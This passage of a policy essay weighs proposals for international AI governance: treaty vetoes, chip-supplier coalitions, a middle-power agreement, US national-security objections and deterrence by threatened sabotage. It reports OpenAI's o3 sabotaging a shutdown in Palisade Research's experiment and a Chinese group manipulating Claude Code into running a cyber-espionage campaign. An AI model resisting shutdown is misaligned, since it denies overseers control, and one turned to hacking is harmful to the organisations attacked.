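China could not use its veto to loosen the training limits, because a deadlock leaves them in place. The danger is that China could block decisions that require action, such as inspecting its territory, ruling against it, or tightening the limits. If research continued in secret and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, two years of deadlock would make the permitted training nine times as effective. The veto also covers the chip trade, so Beijing could stop the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to an American factory.

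Defenders of the design can reply that the United States would have the same veto, and would probably insist on one. Few American senators would ratify a treaty that let other countries order inspectors into American data centres. Neither government would have to rely only on the council for protection, because both would run their own intelligence efforts and the draft allows a member to act alone against a dangerous project. The council would review the action afterwards, but could condemn it only if both members agreed.

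China would also have more freedom outside the treaty than inside it. As a non-party, it could refuse every inspection without needing a veto. The 15-member council in the earlier model treaty could vote to inspect a Chinese site, but its inspectors would still need Beijing's permission to enter.

That reply is convincing for sites in China but much less so for sites elsewhere. As a founder, China could protect a project in a friendly country that would otherwise have to admit inspectors, and the United States could do the same for its friends. The right to act alone is a poor substitute for inspection, since it could mean sabotaging or bombing a site that inspectors might have cleared in a day.

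Better voting rules would solve part of this problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement could do the same, or could deny a vote to any state suspected of sheltering a project. Plan A gives a shared body less to decide. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did.

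A voting rule cannot keep a great power in an agreement it no longer wants. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring may reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A tries to make leaving less rewarding. The United States might put new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, so that if the deal failed, each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war. Both governments would first have to agree to put some of their most valuable computers within the other's reach.

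## The case for starting without China

A treaty that requires both American and Chinese signatures cannot take effect until the two governments agree, which may take years. Several proposals would start with a smaller group and let China in later. Most of them rely on the United States and its allies, who would use their control of advanced chips to set the terms of entry. One relies on the middle powers alone and treats the United States, like China, as an outsider.

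### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which puts restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that have not satisfied international inspectors. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the standards.

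Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59. The restrictions would also not affect most trade, since the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

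To qualify, a country would have to track its advanced chips and regulate its frontier developers to the agency's standards. Belfield expects such regulation to grow gradually. Developers might at first only have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they might need to submit risk assessments before training, open their data centres to auditors and pass independent tests before releasing a model.

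He proposes to build the agreement in four steps:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for the chips it holds, and auditors make random checks. If chips disappear, the blame falls on the last recorded owner.
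3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. For example, a chip could answer a coded signal, and a longer delay than expected would reveal that someone had moved it. Another design would slow or stop a chip that did not receive regular permission to run.
4. Members withhold the best chips from any country outside the International AI Agency.

The first three steps would strengthen existing export controls, so governments could take them without deciding whether they want the treaty. Only the fourth would make safety regulation a condition of trade. It would affect even a country that already had many chips, because the country could not replace them as they became obsolete.

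Belfield sees a clear advantage in having every major AI country in the same agency, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. The United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to the chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese spying. China could still earn looser controls by giving assurances that members could verify. Belfield says this would be better for Beijing than the 2024 controls, which he describes as cutting off all access to advanced chips.

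The terms of that offer are vague. Belfield says only that the members could reassess a country that came into compliance. China would have to satisfy an agency it probably could not join, under standards its rivals had written. In the same paper, Belfield also proposes an AI project run by the United States, its allies and leading companies, which would prolong the present effort to keep China from the most advanced AI. Chinese officials who read both proposals could reasonably doubt that compliance would ever get China the chips.

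Belfield admits that the agreement has three drawbacks. It would encourage countries to smuggle chips, look for training methods that need fewer of them, and build their own supply chains. It would also divide the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. Finally, it could antagonise China further. He replies that export controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. This is a fair defence of the agreement against the status quo, but it does not show that the agreement would bring China in.

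### Other conditions for outsiders

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering countries more in return for joining. Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, took the title from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and work together to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The countries that gained most from AI would pay for the sharing, which could take the form of subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.

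A country that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and perhaps to large amounts of rented computing power and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe wants to make it harder for outsiders to develop, buy or steal such models. He adds that the benefits must be hard to keep after leaving, or a country might collect chips and models and then quit.

O'Keefe would open membership to most countries willing to accept the terms, but he does not settle whether members must be democracies. If democracy is required, the offer gives Beijing no reason to change its AI policy, because no AI policy would qualify China for membership. He concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined.

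A chip coalition could also give different countries different terms. The Biden administration drew up a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips. While the Trump administration was planning a replacement, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and a stronger effort against smuggling to China. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets. In such a system, a country's tier depends heavily on its relations with Washington. If the coalition also applied a safety test, China would find it hard to tell whether it was failing on safety or on its relations with Washington.

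*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the same safety test to every country. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation met agreed minimum standards, much as existing bodies do for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. National regulators would continue to deal with companies, which would make it easier for states to protect industrial secrets.

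Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Sanctions usually fail when each government leaves the expense of enforcing them to others. Here, a government that did not enforce the bans would risk its own certification, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid punishing an offender.

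China would face no special barrier under this scheme. The standards cover only civilian AI, so China would not have to open its military programmes, but military AI would remain without limits. Trager and colleagues accept this because they expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian systems and think military arms control will take longer. They also suggest that a small group of countries might need to start alone. This could make a wider agreement easier to reach, because countries that refused to negotiate could no longer block one.

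The import ban would still hurt China after it had learned to make its own chips, which is an important advantage over withholding them. A Chinese carmaker that used uncertified AI would lose foreign customers no matter who had made the processors. But a customs officer cannot tell from inspecting a car whether AI helped to design it, so the ban would be much easier to apply to AI services than to ordinary goods. China could also respond with trade bans of its own.

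### A middle-power agreement against both superpowers

All these coalitions depend on American cooperation. A later proposal would have middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without assuming that either superpower would help at first. The proposal argues that no middle power can win the race or stop it alone. Their default is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence once it has overwhelming power, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". Such an ally also has little control over whether the superpower builds something that kills everyone.

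Members would accept a system of verification, such as the one MIRI has drafted, and press everyone else to do the same. Like MIRI's coalition, they would restrict trade in AI with non-members. If a non-member pursued dangerous research outside the verification system, the penalties would increase at red lines fixed in advance:

| Stage | Response by the members |
|---|---|
| Country stays outside | Export controls and limits on its AI services |
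| Research crosses the first red lines | Stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions |
| Research becomes more dangerous | Broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation |
| Extreme cases | Members may claim a right of self-defence, as if against an armed attack |

All coalition members would impose each penalty together. An outsider would know beforehand what penalty a given step would bring, and would have to spread any retaliation across all the members.

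The agreement would take effect only when its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, members would not bear the cost of sanctions too weak to work, or provoke a superpower they could not yet influence. As the coalition grew, countries outside it would lose more trade. The drafters hope that the two superpowers' incentives to stay out would eventually reverse, because each could badly damage the other's position by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated from the rest of the world.

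Critics doubt that this could happen in time, because American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters largely agree that trade penalties might fail in that case, so they include the right of self-defence. They also think severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' projects long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent.

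Another objection is that Washington could offer each coalition member a private deal, or threaten it privately, to make leaving early attractive. One of the drafters called this a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. He put more weight on conviction, because he thought a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end its country's independence.

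The reply about penalties is weaker than the one about conviction. A coalition can threaten a defector with lost trade, but some of the members it most needs rely on the United States for their survival. Belfield considers a similar case, in which allies shut out of an American AI project build their own with Dutch and East Asian chip technology. He doubts the plan would be credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. He thinks that a larger defence effort of their own or a British or French nuclear guarantee is unlikely to replace that protection.

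### What leverage the chip suppliers have

The research group Forethought studies the same leverage for a different purpose. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and asks how Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could avoid American domination. It argues that the United States needs their help to beat China, so they should supply chips and diplomatic support in return for access to the best AI on the same commercial terms that American firms get.

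The suppliers need a credible alternative in case Washington refuses. According to Forethought, their only alternative is China, and they would ultimately have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead of to the United States. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments will currently discuss. It also suggests that allies could later demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke the bargain.

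A coalition that wants limits on AI would have trouble using this threat. If the Netherlands offered lithography machines to China in order to press the United States, it would give away the main thing that might persuade China to accept limits. The middle powers could instead threaten to supply neither side. That threat is consistent with a halt, but carrying it out would hurt them more, since their companies would lose their largest customers in both countries and neither superpower would owe them a favor.

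Forethought warns that middle powers' leverage will also shrink the longer they wait, because the United States will have pulled further ahead. It expects that they could demand a pause but that Washington might refuse, particularly if it thought the danger of losing control of AI was low. More modestly, middle powers could use the same leverage to bargain for a seat on the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose.

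### What the middle powers have proposed in 2026

Governments have so far attempted something much milder than the middle-power agreement. In September the President of the Republic of Finland, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal he had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the start, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

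The leaders want companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

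The appeal is not binding. Its signatories did not promise to withhold chips, limit training or punish anyone, and states would still have to negotiate the institution and its powers. The signatories also did not try to exclude China. They addressed the appeal to all UN members, including both superpowers, and any country's leader may still endorse it.

The list of signatories shows how little control over chips this group would have if it tried to enforce its requests:

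| Supplier | Contribution to AI chips | Signed at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | Yes |
| Germany | Specialist inputs and intellectual property | Yes |
| United States | Chip design | No |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | No |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | No |
| Japan | Specialist inputs and intellectual property | No |

The Dutch signature is the most valuable because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips. However, a Dutch embargo would only gradually affect production at the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that already have these machines.

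The signatories also fall short of the population threshold in the middle-power proposal. Even if the Commission's signature counted for the whole European Union, they would represent about 770 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. They would meet the economic threshold, with roughly a quarter of world output. Adding one very populous country, such as India, would be enough to meet the population threshold.

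Carney raised the subject in China in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). He proposed methods of monitoring AI and ways to share lessons from incidents (Agence France-Presse, cited in EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). He had met Xi Jinping the day before. In its account of the meeting, the Canadian government said the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but it gave no mechanism or timetable.

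President Emmanuel Macron of France was not an original signatory of the Støre–Stubb appeal. In November, governments and AI companies made a separate pledge in the Paris declaration to test powerful models and share warnings, as Teige reported in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026).

Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It has also agreed to work more closely with Britain on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These efforts could produce shared standards and trained inspectors for a later treaty. But the title of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*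 (2026) sums up the usual view of their limits, and the signatories have not yet shown that they would make any sacrifice to overcome them.

### Why an excluded China would join

American controls have restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022, and China has responded by trying to build its own supply chain. A chip coalition would have to offer China something better than building its own.

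Foreign chips are worth most to China while its own are far behind. The coalition's offer of chips therefore loses value as Chinese factories improve, and the coalition itself gives China a reason to improve them. This is a serious problem for any plan to found the coalition now and negotiate with China later, because the coalition would have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when its members would be least willing to let China in.

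China might not have to choose between joining and building its own chip industry. Belfield's proposal makes chip sales depend on safety regulation but does not require buyers to give up their own chip industries. China could accept inspections, import chips for a few years while it kept building factories, and leave when it no longer needed the imports. The members would gain some years of compliance and learn a good deal about Chinese data centres. To get more, they would have to ask China to stop building. Beijing would then want a guarantee that no future American president could cut off the supply, which an American-led coalition could not easily give.

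Exclusion could also make China more aggressive. Belfield notes that a rival with no hope of winning the race might threaten sanctions, cyberattacks, a blockade or even military strikes if it could not reach an agreement. A blockade would especially hurt a coalition that gets most of its chips from Taiwan.

A longer-lasting incentive would have to be something China could not make itself. Access to foreign markets is one, which gives the certification scheme an advantage over a pure chip embargo. The scheme would work only if most of China's large customers took part, and China is already competing for their loyalty. Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). O'Keefe also expects Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions to compete with the benefits his coalition would share.

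China also cannot limit American AI on its own. A chip coalition could offer such a limit if its American members accepted the same rules they imposed on China. Belfield's joint project would do less than this, sending China edited risk assessments and evidence that no secret training was under way. China would know more about American progress, but the United States would still be pulling ahead.

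The middle-power agreement makes the better offer, because it would penalise both superpowers for the same research. If China joined, its market would add to the pressure on Washington. But if it joined before the United States, it would have to stop that research while American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute, continued with the chips they already had. China could sensibly take that risk only if the coalition could slow the United States soon afterwards, which would require at least Taiwan and South Korea to stop supplying American companies.

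## The national security case against any binding rules

Supporters of a treaty disagree about when China should join, while their opponents think the United States should not sign one, whoever else does. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, technology policy researchers McBride and Thierer (2025) consider it wise for countries to talk about AI safety but foolish for the United States to accept formally binding limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They consider international AI governance a distraction at best and a way to attack the United States at worst. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

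### American leadership as a security asset

McBride and Thierer treat technological dominance as part of American national security. AI already strengthens cyber defences, makes military systems more autonomous and saves the defence workforce time. AI also brings influence abroad. China is paying for telecommunications networks and data centres in poorer countries, and McBride and Thierer expect it to set the terms for AI there if American companies fall behind. If they are right, a treaty that limits frontier AI weakens national defence even if it never mentions weapons.

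The best evidence for this comes from cybersecurity. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, one of them 27 years old, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let selected defenders use the model first, but an attacker with the same model could have used the flaws to break in. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one.

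McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that fears about AI and weapons were overblown. Since then, both the military value of AI and its dangers have become harder to dismiss. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

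Dodge and Hochberg also point to a case of Chinese spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into working for them. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool did 80–90% of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Dodge and Hochberg report that about four intrusions succeeded.

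They find it telling that China's premier had recently proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. He had done so on 26 July, about seven weeks before Anthropic detected the hackers. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of their article that contains this evidence, and that they edited it.)

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the case shows that hackers working for the Chinese state will use AI against foreign targets. It is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a treaty, because China had not promised to refrain from such attacks. The hackers used an American model, so the American lead did not keep the capability from them, but it did help Anthropic catch them, because their requests passed through the company's systems. If they had run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, no American company would have seen the requests.

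### Why a shared limit would cost the leader most

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind in both models and the hardware to run them. Anything that slows every country helps the one in second place, especially if that country secretly continues development. McBride and Thierer likewise expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up or even move ahead.

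The United States could lose out even if China complied fully. A cap on the size of training runs set close to the largest American ones would immediately stop American companies from scaling up, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it. A cap far below both countries' largest runs would stop both at the same time, but the United States would give up more growth because it has far more chips.

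Some people who want AI development to slow down accept much of this argument. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. Chen reports that he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead over China.

Dodge and Hochberg use DeepSeek-R1 as their example of what a follower can gain. They think DeepSeek almost certainly trained the model on the outputs of Western models, although the Western companies forbid this. The training reportedly cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. A Chinese company had given away a model good enough for many tasks, which made it harder for American companies to earn back what they spend on frontier models.

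This kind of copying happens without a treaty, and halting frontier AI development would leave less to copy. DeepSeek's success is therefore a better reason to guard access to American models than to reject a shared limit.

Dodge and Hochberg make a more direct objection to treaties that reward their members. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme offered nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Chips or computing time offered as a reward for joining an AI treaty would likewise strengthen China, the country opponents of a treaty most want to hold back. Inspectors could supervise China's use of the chips, but Chinese engineers would keep whatever they learned from using them.

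### Who would keep the promise

In the United States, courts enforce the laws that implement a treaty, so companies would more or less obey it. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese Communist Party, which stands above China's courts, would make sure that Chinese developers did not obey it. They cite German and Soviet violations of earlier arms agreements, and they accuse China of taking the benefits of trade deals while using its power to block their enforcement. McBride and Thierer expect countries in general to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and doubt that any AI agreement will ever bind illiberal countries.

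Cheating could also leave the honest side knowing less about the technology. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons they covered, while a country that ignored the rules went on learning. This is a serious problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research as well as training. If China secretly continued the banned research, American scientists might not recognise what China had found.

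The two articles make opposite predictions about whether China would join a treaty. McBride and Thierer think it probably would not, and mention that it refused to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg think China is eager for a treaty because it intends to cheat. If refusing and accepting a treaty both prove bad faith, nothing China does could count in its favour.

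Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of evasion concerns American restrictions:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud. They had allegedly misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up.
- Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.
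- Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally barred the region.

These cases show that buyers will get around weak enforcement, but not that China broke an agreement, since it never accepted the American restrictions and renting chips through the cloud did not break American law at the time. The cases also do not fit the idea that rules more or less enforce themselves in open societies, because two of the three routes used American companies' own services.

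The difference between the two legal systems is still a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on promises. The difference matters less if foreign inspectors can check Chinese data centres themselves, because the treaty would then depend less on Chinese courts.

### Whether AI can be counted like missiles

A missile has one purpose, and an inspector can count missiles. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with no change an inspector could see. They describe AI competition as a contest over industrial inputs such as chip time, engineers and electricity. In their view, none of these can be usefully inspected or capped under a treaty.

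McBride and Thierer similarly contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear agreements had a clear goal, and many of the components were scarce, expensive or too bulky to move easily. An AI agreement's goal is much less clear, since even people within one country disagree about what makes a model safe. Inspectors would also need extensive access to models, training data and private code. Companies had already refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models, and they would have more reason to refuse a foreign rival.

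These objections are strong against a treaty that regulates how people use AI or how models behave. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is vulnerable to them because its auditors would have to examine each model and agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids much of the problem by limiting chips and training operations. Under its training limits, an inspector who found a training run above 10²⁴ operations would not have to decide whether the model was meant for legal work or hacking.

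Governments have regulated other technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Manufacturers use the chemical thiodiglycol in inks, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare plants that handle more than a set amount, and inspectors visit some of them. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium that could go into a reactor or a bomb. In both cases, negotiators chose a quantity that inspectors could measure. AI rules could use the number of computing operations in the same way, though this measure would become less useful as algorithms improve.

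Dodge and Hochberg's own policy weakens their claim that nobody can police the inputs. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips that buyers already have, and a government has to track chips to withhold them. Their policy does need less information than a treaty would, because an exporter has to know only where a chip went, while a treaty inspector also has to know what the chip is doing inside a rival's data centre.

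The general-purpose argument is most persuasive about the civilian benefits that would be lost. Unlike a limit on missiles, which takes nothing away from hospitals or factories, a limit on training large models would also hold back useful civilian models, even with exceptions for work such as medicine.

### What governments have said

The American and British governments have given narrower reasons for their refusals than commentators often attribute to them.

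At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not. According to the Law Gazette, the American government gave no reasons, so the Gazette looked for clues in Vice President JD Vance's speech there.

In the speech transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance made two arguments that bear on a treaty. He warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off, and he promised to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. However, he did not reject international rules altogether, and asked for ones that encouraged the creation of AI.

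The main foreign rules he criticised were European laws on online content and privacy. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, interpreted the speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. That is a fair reading, but a law on social media is very different from an agreement with China to limit training runs.

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the British government agreed with much of the statement. It declined to sign because the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about AI and national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a government spokesperson also denied that Britain was following the United States.

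Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal as a sign that Britain might keep working closely with American partners. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments seemed to have contrary reasons, and that Britain found the statement too vague.

Britain's stated reasons are not an objection to binding rules, since a more precise text might have satisfied Britain. In his September 2025 speech *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy told the UN Security Council that countries had an opportunity to build new safeguards.

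By contrast, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He wanted progress to come from free citizens, cooperating statesmen and independent nations. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

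Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interprets the Security Council speech as a rejection of all international oversight. But Kratsios spoke about control by international bodies, which leaves open whether he would oppose a treaty between two governments. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from an American think tank, infers that the administration also doubts that AI is dangerous enough to justify global rules. The speech supports this inference well, because Kratsios called existential risk an ideological fixation.

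On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's appeal, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some guardrails without naming any, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, but called losing the American edge over China a national security threat. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

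Trump and Johnson argued that the United States should not fall behind China. A rule that bound both countries and preserved the American lead would address that concern, but China would have little reason to accept it.

### Whether outside rules would endanger national defence

Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* endorses a simple version of Kratsios's objection, that the UN should not dictate American policy on AI. A country's government has to defend it and answer to its voters, whereas officials of an international body have to do neither. If the body misjudged a threat, the country would suffer the consequences.

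However, a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it. The United States has also accepted foreign inspection of its defences before. Under the 2010 New START treaty, Russian inspectors could visit American nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, and American leaders agreed to this because their own inspectors could do the same in Russia. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also give the United States a veto.

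McBride and Thierer object on constitutional grounds that limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech and access to knowledge. They do not want other countries to pressure the United States into giving up First Amendment protections. A treaty could not remove those protections, because the Supreme Court stated in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. But the Constitution might prevent the United States from enforcing some restrictions on research, a difficulty China would not face.

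A country's consent to a treaty is a weaker answer to the national security objection when the treaty is hard to leave. Under the withdrawal terms Scher and colleagues propose, an American president who later decided that defence required a larger model would have to give up the country's large chip clusters to leave. New START did not require a departing country to give up its missiles.

Negotiators could leave military AI out of the treaty, as Trager and colleagues propose. This would protect each government's freedom to defend itself, but it is risky because an army and a hospital could use the same general-purpose model. If military projects had no limits, a government could continue banned training by moving it to a defence laboratory.

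### Denying China the inputs without a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg accept the central premise of the argument that only a few states need to be bound. They write that the key inputs, including computing power, chipmaking tools, chip designs and trained people, are for now "concentrated in Western and allied hands". But they draw the opposite conclusion to treaty supporters, and would use control of these inputs to weaken China and its partners while American companies moved "as quickly as possible".

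Their policy would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud computing, software, designs and skilled people. They cite estimates that the advantage from controlling these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could extend it to ten. If they mean "half-life" literally, between a quarter and a half of the advantage would remain after ten years.

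Dodge and Hochberg call this approach unilateral because it does not need China's agreement, but it does need help from the allies that supply chips and chipmaking tools. They would pressure these allies to keep refusing Chinese orders. They would also promote the allies' industries, which may be enough to persuade countries that already fear China to cooperate.

Unlike a treaty, denying China chips can begin at once, and a mistake about China's intentions does little harm because China never receives the chips. Denial also matches much of what Vance promised in Paris, although Dodge and Hochberg criticise the Trump administration for paying too little attention to China's political aims.

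The policy does nothing, however, to limit the most advanced projects, which are American. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence for concern about those projects. In a 2025 experiment, the research group Palisade Research gave models a task and then tried to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such systems are developing, in a layman's phrase, "a mind of their own", and that governments must control their spread. But o3 was an American company's model. Keeping chips from China would not have made it easier to shut down, and faster development would leave less time to find out why it resisted.

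The American government has already shown that it will restrain its own companies for security reasons without a treaty requiring it. In June 2026, after researchers reportedly got round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, the Commerce Department told the company to treat the models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release, though it has since released later versions of Fable. Dodge and Hochberg call the order vague and think no leading model could meet such a standard, but the episode still shows that the government can intervene quickly when it sees a danger.

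### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Another alternative would restrain American projects as well as Chinese ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang call it mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. In the AI version, a state that tries to gain overwhelming power through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to try.

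The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly interfere with its training, attack its data centre or power supply with cyber weapons, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in this position, because large AI projects are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response and by building large data centres far from cities. They also want to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and to increase American chip production.

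This form of deterrence addresses Dodge and Hochberg's fear of cheating because neither side has to trust the other, but each side must know how close its rival is to a dangerous system. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but an AI project might cross the critical point without anyone outside noticing. A government that attacked too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. If it attacked too late, the developers might already have copied the finished model to other sites.

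| Approach | Whose cooperation the United States needs | What it must know about China | Effect on American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with China | China and the chip suppliers | Where chips are and what they are training | Limits fixed in the treaty |
| Denial | The chip suppliers | Whether restricted chips, services or people are reaching it | No limit |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody | How close its projects are to a decisive advantage | China may attack a bid for dominance |

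Denial and deterrence are hard to combine. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to become strong enough in AI to prevail at every level of a conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. Strict export controls would increase the danger Belfield described, that a rival with no hope of winning the race would attack. For deterrence to work, Washington would have to accept that China could stop an American project, and many people oppose a treaty to avoid giving China that power.

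## What China says it wants, and its own security objections

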